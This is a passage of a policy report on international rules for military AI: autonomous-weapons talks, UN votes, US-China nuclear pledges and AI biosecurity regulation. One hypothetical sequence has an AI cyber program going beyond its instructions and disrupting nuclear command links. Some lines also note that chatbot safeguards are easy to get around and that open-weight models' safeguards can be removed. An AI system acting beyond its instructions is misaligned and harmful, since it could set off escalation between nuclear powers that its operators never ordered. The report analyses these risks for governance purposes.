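| Proposal in a conference document | A new, binding protocol | Draft for the members' meeting in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument whose legal nature is still open | Report to the members' meeting in 2028 | 10 a year |

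Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, which cited the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The experts will instead "elaborate" an instrument. In diplomacy, agreeing to negotiate usually implies that the result will be an agreement between states, which governments might later be pressed to join. Opponents of a treaty can help "elaborate" an instrument without accepting that there should be a treaty.

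The new mandate still goes further than the previous one. From 2024 to 2026 the experts could only formulate elements for an instrument, but now they are to write the instrument itself. It should set out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states can put that law into practice. The experts will also consider whether the law needs developing, and recommend whether members should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. Their first session is due on 1–5 March 2027.

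The conference also failed to adopt its agenda or rules of procedure, and it could not formally review how the existing protocols were working. Its final document does not name the states that objected or give their reasons. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said she was disappointed that members had lost the chance to review the convention at a time of growing conflict and civilian casualties.

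She nonetheless called the mandate a "significant achievement", according to Anews, and said that a binding treaty was still possible. Thöni used the same words. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from the third day of the conference, had urged governments to "act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force". Afterwards the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, but saw the large number of states in favour of negotiating as a strong signal. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Federico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, according to Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency drawing on Reuters.

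The critics have the stronger case about what happens next. The experts must adopt their 2028 report by consensus, so any state that objected to the word "negotiate" can also block a recommendation for a protocol. The open wording about legal form postponed this dispute for two years without making it easier to resolve.

### How has the General Assembly voted?

The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions on autonomous weapons by majority vote, but they are not binding. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on the subject every year since 2023.

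| Year | In favour | Against | Abstaining | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | In favour | Against |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | In favour | Against |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against | Against |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against | Against |

The vote totals have hardly changed, but the resolutions have become more demanding. In 2025, the UN General Assembly asked the CCW's members to complete the experts' elements "with a view to future negotiations". The October 2026 draft called on them to proceed to negotiations, and it received seven more votes than the previous year's text. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it.

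The United States has changed its position the most, supporting the resolutions under President Joe Biden and opposing them since Donald Trump returned to office. In 2023 it was the only one of the three largest military powers to vote in favour, while China abstained.

China abstained again in 2026. A few weeks earlier, at a meeting to prepare for the review conference, its delegate had welcomed the experts' report and supported "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies" within the CCW. He expected members to reach a mutually acceptable mandate through "consensus-based negotiations", according to the UN transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. His short statement did not say whether the rules should be binding. China can support these negotiations at little risk, because the consensus rule lets it block any text it dislikes.

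### How would three definitions treat the same weapon?

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose an officer sets the area and the kind of target. The munition then selects a target and attacks it without further human approval, but its operator can call it back at any point before the final dive.

This munition fits the experts' description of an autonomous weapon. The recall button makes no difference, because the munition can finish the attack if nobody presses it. It would fall outside the description if the officer both sent it against a tank column that scouts had already found and decided when it should attack.

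China's definition is much narrower. In a working paper for the experts in 2022, it divided autonomous weapons into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" ones and gave the unacceptable kind five features:

- The weapon carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target.
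- It learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expected.

A weapon appears to need every feature on the list to fall into the category. The munition lacks at least two, because the officer limits its task and the operator can recall it. China would probably put it in the "acceptable" category, which covers weapons that stay under human control, that people can suspend at any time and that comply with the law of war.

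A ban on the autonomous weapons that China classes as unacceptable would restrict armed forces very little. Few commanders would want a weapon that they cannot stop and that attacks regardless of the target, since it might attack their own troops. China has said since 2018 that it favours banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, and its definition of unacceptable weapons helps to explain how it can say so while developing autonomous weapons itself.

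The US Department of Defense defines autonomous weapons more broadly. Under its Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, traces the most common definition to this directive, first issued in 2012. Sari (2026), in a comparison of definitions, cites the January 2023 version and points out that its "operator" is always a person. The munition counts as autonomous under the directive, and because someone can override it, it is also classed as "operator-supervised".

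The directive does not ban any of these weapons, but it requires that they allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials say that what is "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation. An officer may also exercise this judgement before the attack, when deciding where to send the weapon and what it may strike. The munition would pass this test if its designers had shown in realistic trials that it stays within the area and time the commander intended. Senior officials would have to approve it before development and again before troops received it, because the exemptions for supervised weapons mostly cover defensive uses, such as shooting down incoming missiles.

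The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses almost the same definition as the United States but proposes very different rules. Its definition adds that the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile". In August the ICRC (2026) worded its proposed ban on targeting people to cover weapons "designed or used" to be triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This wording closely follows the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ban would make a munition designed to detect and strike people illegal, even if its operator could recall it.

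If the munition looks for tanks, the Red Cross would allow it within limits, because a tank is a military objective by its nature and the profile describes the vehicle, even though there are people inside. The Red Cross would restrict the search area and flight time, keep the weapon away from civilians, and require supervision. It would not let the munition look for lorries, because a lorry becomes a military objective only when an army uses it. If the munition's software kept learning after launch, so that its user could no longer predict what it would attack, the Red Cross's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would apply whatever the target.

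| Rule | If the munition looks for tanks | If it looks for people |
|---|---|---|
| China's 2022 paper | Acceptable if people keep control and obey the law of war | The same |
| US directive | Allowed after testing and senior approval | The same |
| Red Cross proposal | Limited in area, time and use near civilians | Banned |
| Experts' elements of September 2026 | Suitable limits on area, time and targets, without binding force | No specific ban; existing law applies |

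An operator's ability to recall an autonomous munition may be a weaker safeguard than it seems. Armies want these munitions partly because an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot. When the link fails, the operator can't recall the munition either. China's paper does not make clear whether a weapon counts as impossible to stop if it can be stopped in principle but not under jamming. A munition that returned or disarmed itself on losing contact would remove the doubt, but it would be less useful under jamming.

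### Is existing law enough?

Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, because humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI. It added that autonomous weapons can reduce harm to civilians and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. The United States made a more practical case for a non-binding document in its paper for the review conference, arguing that states can revise such a document as technology and military practice change, and can apply it without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

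The existing rules are broad enough to cover autonomous weapons. An army that releases a weapon it knows cannot tell soldiers from civilians already breaks the law, whatever software the weapon runs. A more accurate weapon could spare civilians whom an artillery barrage would have killed. India added that members face different security conditions and warned against stigmatising new technology.

Supporters of a treaty reply that general duties do not specify how much autonomy is too much. The law requires feasible precautions, but it does not state how large an area a munition may search or for how long. One army might let a munition search an empty training ground for ten minutes, another might let one search a town for six hours, and both could say they had taken precautions. Austria warned the preparatory meeting of a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Targeting people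 raises a further difficulty, because it is illegal to attack a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and a weapon that can recognise a uniform may not be able to recognise either condition.

Responsibility for mistakes is also disputed. Humanitarian law places duties on states and people, not machines, which is consistent with the argument that no legal gap exists. But if a munition does something its commander could not have foreseen, a court may find it hard to convict the commander, and the designers may have followed all their instructions. The elements make people responsible but don't specify who would be responsible in such a case. France listed the practical side of accountability among the subjects that still needed work.

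The CCW's ban on blinding lasers added a specific rule to general law before any army had used such lasers in war, and 111 states had joined that protocol by May 2026. The Red Cross wants the same for autonomous weapons. According to 日本時事新聞, it complained in a paper for the conference that the experts had not agreed on any specific prohibition or restriction and had largely confirmed general principles. Its proposed ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but did not reach the final text. The comparison with lasers is imperfect because armed forces had other lasers and could give up the blinding kind with little loss, while many of them now regard autonomy as central to how they will fight.

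The supporters of a treaty have the better legal argument, because the rules that both sides accept do not resolve the questions that the munition raises. The American point about keeping a text up to date supports putting technical details in a part that members can revise. It is less clearly a reason to reject any binding rule. Japan raised the harder objection in 2024, when it argued that rules need the participation of the states with advanced technology and preferred effective rules to legally binding ones. A protocol without China, North Korea, Russia and the United States would restrict Japan's forces but none of those countries' weapons.

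States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as others did with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after it had failed to ban either. Those treaties stigmatised the weapons and led many countries to destroy their stocks. But China, Russia and the United States joined neither, and Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left the mine treaty, citing the threat from Russia. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned in September against moving them outside the CCW. Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the CCW, which sets out how members can call a conference on new protocols. It also proposed cutting the experts' meetings to five days a year if their next mandate repeated the last one.

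## What limits are proposed for other military uses of AI?

The Geneva talks cover only autonomous weapons. Armed forces also use AI to sort intelligence, recommend targets, plan operations, pass on orders and break into computer networks. No treaty deals specifically with these uses, but governments have made political declarations about them at a series of summits, at the United Nations and once at a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents.

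Software that only gives advice can still influence an attack. Suppose a program combines satellite images with intercepted phone calls and gives an officer a ranked list of 80 buildings to bomb that day. The weapons are not autonomous, because the officer approves every strike, but with one minute for each building, the officer may do little more than accept the ranking. Chen Yixin, China's state security minister, wrote in September 2026 that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and cited AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran, according to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

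### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea launched the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which cover every military use of AI. Each of the three summits so far has produced a non-binding document that states could endorse.

| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
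| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 on the day, 45 by July | No | No |

The figures for The Hague and Seoul come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies. The 45 countries listed in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, include three nuclear-armed states: France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom. Delegations from 85 countries attended the summit.

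The A Coruña document contains 20 principles. States affirm that humans are responsible for AI-powered weapons, and they undertake to assess risks, test systems thoroughly and train their operators. They also agree to share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security". An international commission that the summits had set up had recommended a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for talks and a network of experts, but RSIS found none of these in the document.

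The United States had endorsed the two earlier documents, and China the one from The Hague. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026), also for Reuters, gives no reason from either government for staying out in 2026. Delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies than in earlier years. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear being the only ones to accept them. These remarks may explain the low turnout in general, but they are weak evidence of why the United States and China stayed out.

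The American change of course was visible before the summit opened. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, a preview published that week, predicted that the United States would not drive the discussions as it had before. China's refusal in Seoul may have had a narrower cause, the document's wording on nuclear weapons. The document called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons, which covers the systems that warn and advise a leader as well as the order to fire. Two months later Xi Jinping accepted a pledge that covered only the decision itself. The timing suggests that the broader wording was part of the reason China refused in Seoul, but China did not confirm this.

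### The American Political Declaration

The United States presented its own text in The Hague in February 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states have endorsed the final version of November 2023, but China and Russia have not. Its main commitments concern how armed forces build and manage AI:

- Lawyers review new systems for compliance with humanitarian law.
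- Senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences, including weapons.
- Each system has a defined purpose, and the armed forces test it for that purpose throughout its life.
- Operators learn what a system can't do and how to avoid trusting it too readily.
- People can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

The declaration bans nothing. Its value lies in getting many armed forces to adopt procedures similar to those the United States largely had in place already. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* recounts that the first version also repeated American policy from 2022 by calling for humans "in the loop" in all nuclear decision-making. The final version dropped this call.

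The Trump administration has neither withdrawn the declaration nor promoted it much. *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, from the US Department of Defense's Irregular Warfare Center, notes that the declaration "appears to be receiving little attention". Other states can still follow its procedures, but without American meetings and pressure they have less reason to show that they do.

### How did the two countries vote at the General Assembly?

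The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where every state has a vote. Their resolutions on military AI are separate from those on autonomous weapons. In the 2024 resolution, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, focusing on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons. In 2025 it arranged informal discussions in Geneva for June 2026. Another 2025 resolution dealt with AI in the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons.

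| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, committee vote, November 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 | Did not oppose or abstain | Did not oppose or abstain |
| Military AI, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against | Did not oppose or abstain |
| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against | Abstained |

The 2024 figures come from the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, which lists only North Korea and Russia as opponents. Burundi, Israel and the United States joined them a year later, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China's position at the UN is therefore now closer to the majority's than the US position is, although China has refused the last two summit documents.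 The resolution mainly arranged more discussion, so supporting it commits China to little.

The Assembly went further in the nuclear resolution, demanding that states maintain "human control and oversight" over their nuclear command systems, including the parts that use AI. France, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, and RSIS reports that every other nuclear-armed state either opposed it or abstained. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, so their votes suggest that they object more to other states setting conditions on their arsenals than to human control itself.

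### What did Biden and Xi agree about nuclear weapons?

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Each government reported this in its own account of the meeting, but they signed no agreement. American officials had been asking China for such a pledge for months. Experts from the two countries had already found common ground on it in the Track II dialogue that the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019, according to Brookings (2025).

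The statement covers one moment, the decision to use the weapons. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* distinguishes it from the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the whole network of sensors, computers and links that informs a leader and carries the order. Three gaps matter most:

- **Early warning.** AI could mistake harmless sensor readings for incoming missiles. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported an American launch that had not happened, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. A leader who believed such a report and ordered retaliation would have kept to the 2024 wording.
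- **Advice on targets and responses.** An AI system could choose which options a leader sees. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure may get "algorithm-generated menus of response options" that leave out creative alternatives.
- **Delivery systems.** The statement does not say how far an uncrewed submarine or aircraft with a nuclear weapon on board may act by itself, either before the order or after it.

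The first two gaps are more serious when time is short. If a country plans to launch before enemy missiles land, its leader may have only minutes to decide, as retired Lieutenant General John Shanahan explains in Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Nobody could recheck the raw sensor data in that time. A few weeks after the Lima meeting, Saltini and Pan (2024) argued in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that human control of the launch decision would leave such risks in place. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" but would keep it subordinate to people, according to Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*. The pledge allows this policy, and it also allows the steps leading to a launch decision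 to become faster and more automated.

Some critics think the pledge was worth little because it was easy to make. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that an elected leader who proposed giving AI the launch decision would soon lose office, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share such power. China's command structure already reserves the decision for the chairman of the Central Military Commission, Xi Jinping. The critics are probably right that the pledge changed neither country's plans. But it did give the two governments agreed wording that they could extend, at a time when they shared little other arms control.

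The danger posed by the gaps may depend more on countries' arsenals than on their software. Horowitz (2026) argues that AI's effect on nuclear stability depends fundamentally on second-strike capability, a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that is sure its submarines would survive can wait and check a warning. Fear of losing missiles on the ground gives a government more reason to automate, and a rule about software would do little to remove that fear.

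President Donald Trump does not appear to have repeated the wording of the 2024 Lima statement. CNAS (2026), an American defence think tank, was still urging him in May 2026 to reaffirm it and to move talks on AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts. After Trump and Xi met in Washington that September, the Chinese account included the statement that "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, thinks this line echoes the Lima statement, but it does not mention nuclear weapons. She cites the American account only for a new dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remarks in November about human involvement in military decisions were broader but vaguer than the Lima statement.

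A new project at the University of Pennsylvania is based on the idea that nuclear weapons may still be the most promising area for rules on AI. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that concern about AI has kept some cooperation going where traditional arms control has stalled.

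### The Sisson and Jiang proposals

Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, both members of the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue, have tried to extend the Lima statement. Brookings published their proposals as *Advancing human control of military AI* shortly before the September summit. The two wrote separately, one from each country's perspective, and their recommendations overlap but are not identical.

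#### Cyberattacks on nuclear command

Sisson would let only humans initiate an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would have both governments declare two red lines, that AI may not decide by itself to use nuclear weapons and may not attack nuclear command systems autonomously. Both proposals aim to prevent a sequence like this:

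1. One country's AI program is working inside the other's military networks. It malfunctions, goes beyond its instructions or falls under an outsider's control.
2. It disrupts a link that carries nuclear orders. Its operators may have been interested only in conventional forces, but the same satellite channels can serve both.
3. The defenders detect the damage and can't tell whether anyone ordered it. If someone did, missiles may follow, and the defenders may soon be unable to send an order to retaliate.
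4. With minutes to decide, their leaders put nuclear forces on alert or strike back. The other government, which ordered nothing, now sees preparations for war.

Requiring a person to authorise the attack is meant to stop the sequence at the beginning. The rule would not by itself stop software that ignores its instructions, so a government that took it seriously would also have to keep autonomous programs away from these networks. That would be hard because it would have to know where the networks are, and no government will tell a rival where its nuclear communications run.

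The rule would also permit an attack on nuclear command if a human ordered it, which could frighten the victim just as much. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, has proposed a stricter pledge that neither country use AI at all to interfere with the other's nuclear command. He proposed it in a reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, an earlier exchange among members of the dialogue. Kahl's pledge is clearer, because whether it was broken would not depend on who authorised the attack. It is also a bigger concession for any armed force that wants to be able to disable enemy missiles through their networks before launch.

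#### Civilian infrastructure

Jiang would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. An AI attack on a power company could spread to hospitals, and patients might die before either government knew what had happened. In Sisson's model of a crisis, a failure or decision leads to an action, and the country that suffers its effects responds. Civilian deaths put leaders under public pressure to respond quickly, and a military response that also uses AI creates another chance of failure. Protecting these networks would remove one likely cause of the first deaths.

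In 2015 a UN group of experts, including Americans and Chinese, already agreed on a voluntary norm against damaging another country's critical infrastructure. The United States has since accused Chinese hackers of hiding in American power and water networks in preparation for a conflict, which China denies. In October 2025 China accused the United States of breaching its national time centre (Jiang, 2026). Another general promise would probably meet the same suspicion. The scope of such a promise is also disputed, because a power station that supplies a city may also supply a naval base.

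#### A shared definition of human control

Jiang's third idea addresses the risk that both governments could promise "meaningful human control" but mean different things by it. Suppose an American commander approves a plan that lets software counter-attack any intruder for the next month, and regards this as human control, while Chinese officials assume that a person approves each counter-attack. When the software strikes back in the third week, the Chinese officials conclude that Washington lied, and they may then disbelieve its later assurances too.

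A definition of human control would have to specify how involved a person must be in each use. A person may approve each action, supervise and be able to intervene, or play no part once the system is running. Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua researcher who took part in the exchange with Kahl, would require one of the first two arrangements for nuclear command and eventually allow the third for some surveillance and supply systems. He adds that the person in charge is often there only for "formal approval or symbolic oversight", so a useful definition would also have to cover the time and information that person has.

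Vague wording, however, often makes agreement possible, and the two governments already differ widely on how to define autonomous weapons. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang himself wants more research on real military systems to learn what meaningful control looks like in practice. The dialogue published a glossary of AI terms in August 2024, which at least gives the experts a starting point. A separate definition for each use, beginning with nuclear command, seems more achievable than one for all military AI.

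#### A military hotline

The last proposal is a US-China military hotline for AI incidents. Jiang worries that the two countries' automated defences could trigger each other. Software in one country might detect suspicious activity and respond automatically, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understands what happened. A hotline would let one side explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

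The call could not stop an exchange between machines that lasts seconds, but it could influence what people decide afterwards, and their decision may be what starts a war. It can only help if the other side answers. After the United States found a Chinese surveillance balloon over its territory in February 2023, Chinese officials refused to take American calls on the existing military line. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, blames a rigid hierarchy in which nobody wants to speak to the Americans until the leadership has settled its response, which can take days.

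Trust is also a problem, because a government that had ordered an attack could call it an accident. Kahl suggests that the two sides agree in advance how to verify voice and text messages, so that neither mistakes an AI-generated fake for an official one. He also suggests that they set standard procedures for incidents. Such procedures might partly meet Freeman's objection if leaders authorised duty officers beforehand to confirm an incident and promise an investigation. Officers could do this without explaining or apologising for anything. China's leaders would still have to delegate that authority, and they evidently had not done so in 2023.

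#### How have the governments responded?

Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. The Straits Times reports that China's foreign ministry has made AI a formal responsibility of its arms control department, which also handles nuclear weapons and missiles. In June, Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in Geneva that military AI could lead to miscalculation and that weapons should remain under human control. The United States divides this work among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and others. Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage, while Beijing insists that safety must not be used as a pretext for technological barriers.

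## How could AI in biology be regulated across borders?

Rules on AI in biology would mostly have to apply to companies and laboratories, not armed forces, and would have to cover two different kinds of software. General chatbots answer questions on any subject, so they might give beginners some of a trained biologist's expertise and increase the number of people able to do harm. Biological AI models predict or design molecules, which is of little use to anyone who can't make and test them, so these models might instead increase what a skilled team could do.

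### How much do chatbots help beginners?

The main evidence on beginners is still *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial and the largest of its kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Of these, 77 were chosen at random to use the newest chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless, and nobody taught the participants how to do the work.

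Four of the chatbot users (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the others (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. More of the chatbot users succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), and they did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a chatbot made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the chatbot made success less likely, to 2.62.

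Almost everybody failed, so the main result is weak evidence either way. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot users to finish. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The design made the work too easy in some respects, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. But it may also have understated the danger, because the participants were beginners with four hours' training in using chatbots, and nobody had specialised biology software or an automated laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

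The reason the beginners failed affects what to expect from newer models. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests they lacked practical skills that text conveys badly. But according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, later analysed the participants' conversations and found that the chatbots had frequently given wrong advice. Developers can probably correct wrong advice faster than a chatbot can teach someone to handle cells, so the trial's result may not hold for long.

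Tests of written plans are more worrying. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the American Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring a biological weapon when a leading AI model helped them. This fits the ratings that OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models in April 2026, although those rest mainly on the companies' own judgement. Someone with a good plan would still have to do all the laboratory work.

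### What can biological models design?

Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, used biological AI models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They released their results in 2025, and *Science* published them on 6 August 2026. The team tried roughly 300 designs. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that sixteen worked and that they could help develop new treatments. These viruses have some of the smallest and best-studied genomes in biology, so the result does not show that a model could design a working genome for a virus that infects people.

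In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Jack Goldsmith, an AI governance specialist in Sydney, judges that biological design tools do not yet appear able to create or modify pathogens that would be dangerous on a large scale. The evidence suggests that the users of concern are different for chatbots and biological models, so a rule written for one will suit the other poorly.

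### Testing before release

A testing rule would require developers or government specialists to check a model for dangerous abilities before its public release. Biologists can question a chatbot, for example, and judge whether its answers would help someone build a weapon. If so, the developer would have to strengthen the safeguards, restrict access or hold the model back.

Such tests would stop a company from unknowingly releasing a dangerous model, but they would be less reliable at measuring how dangerous it is. Chatbots outperform experts on some written biology tests, yet the beginners in the 2025 trial gained little from using them, perhaps because they could not recognise a wrong answer. A trained biologist could, so a model's score may overstate how much it helps a novice and be a poor guide to how much it helps a professional. A test of one model also misses what a user could do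 by combining it with other software and laboratory robots.

Biological models are harder to test, because their output may be a molecule that nobody has ever made. Making it to see whether it is dangerous could create the hazard that the test is meant to prevent. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), which came out of an international dialogue, suggests safe substitute experiments in such cases. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that a group of researchers found developers often release new biological models "without conducting basic safety assessments". Many of these developers are university groups with no safety staff, so a government that required testing would probably also have to provide the testers.

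### Would a compute threshold work?

Governments cannot test every model, so they need a way to choose which ones to test. One way is to count the arithmetic operations used to train each model. President Joe Biden's order on AI of October 2023 set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations for most models, and at 10²³, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies training models above the threshold had to tell the government what they planned to train, how they would protect the finished model and how it performed in safety tests. The order did not forbid them to build or release any model. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

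A common rule of thumb gives the number of operations as six times the model's parameters (its adjustable internal values) times the units of training data. Applied to Evo, the Arc Institute's family of genome models, it shows how the threshold would have worked:

| Model | Parameters | Units of training data | Operations | Over 10²³? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo (2024) | 7 billion | 300 billion | about 1.3 × 10²² | No, about an eighth of the threshold |
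| Evo 2, smaller version (2025) | 7 billion | 2.4 trillion | about 1.0 × 10²³ | On the line |
| Evo 2, larger version (2025) | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | about 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Yes, 22 times the threshold |

The threshold would have covered the largest model but not the first Evo, although the team that designed the working viruses used both generations of the Evo family. It would also not have covered the software that designed the snakebite proteins, which needed far less computing power and learned mainly from the shapes of proteins, whereas the order counted only sequences. The order also could not bind developers in China.

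The threshold would also have become less accurate over time. As computing gets cheaper, more harmless models would cross it. A current AI chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 70,000 hours to perform 10²³ of them. Three hundred such chips would finish in ten days and, at two dollars per chip-hour, cost about $140,000, which a well-funded university group can afford. Meanwhile, better methods and data let smaller models do what once took a large one, so some capable models would fall below the threshold. A developer can also train a finished model a little further on specialised data, which adds ability with very few extra operations.

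The INHR recommendations favour thresholds based on what a model can do. These would measure the danger more directly, but they require testing the model, whereas a developer knows the number of operations before training begins. A compute threshold is therefore more useful for deciding which models to test than which are dangerous, and regulators would have to revise it every year or two.

### Who may use the models?

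A developer can keep a model on its own computers and decide who uses it. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes sorting tools into risk tiers and setting checks for each tier. Anyone might use a low-risk tool, while the developer of a riskier one would verify each user's identity and reasons for using it. OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-Rosalind takes a similar approach. Managed access also lets the developer see how people use the tool and cut off anyone who misuses it.

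These checks would stop an anonymous user with no plausible reason to want the tool, but not a qualified scientist who intended harm or a thief who copied the model. They would also burden honest users unevenly. A researcher at a famous university can prove her identity in minutes, but a small laboratory in a poorer country may struggle to convince a foreign company that it is legitimate.

Chatbot companies sell to everyone, so they cannot restrict access in the same way and instead rely on safeguards that block dangerous requests. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, argues that these safeguards are easy to get around and also obstruct legitimate work. Its writer was researching an article on biosecurity policy and found that Anthropic's system kept switching to a weaker model.

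### Why do open-weight models weaken national rules?

Anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and run it without the developer's knowledge. The developer cannot recall it, and a user with some skill can remove its safeguards. A government could forbid its own companies to release such a model, but its citizens could still download one from abroad. Goldsmith adds that developers of open models often collaborate online under pseudonyms, so no single state can supervise them.

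China matters most here because many of its leading companies release open-weight models. ChinaTalk reports that top Chinese models score about as well as Western ones on tests of potentially harmful biological knowledge, but have significantly less effective safeguards. If that is right, a malicious user could easily avoid strict American rules for closed models by using a Chinese open-weight model instead.

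People who favour open release reply that open models let outside scientists check how a tool works, adapt it to a neglected disease and use it on private data without sending the data to a company. They also argue that open models should be compared with what people can already find online. The 2025 trial gives that argument some support, since the group with only the internet did about as well, but the models in it are more than a year old. The comparison is harder to make for biological models, because search engines can't design proteins.

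Others accept the danger and propose narrower limits. Under the INHR recommendations, governments would consider when to restrict open models, for example those trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. Most biological software would remain open. Goldsmith would have intelligence services watch online forums for signs that people are building dangerous models, and share warnings even with China. This might catch people who discuss their plans, but not someone who works alone.

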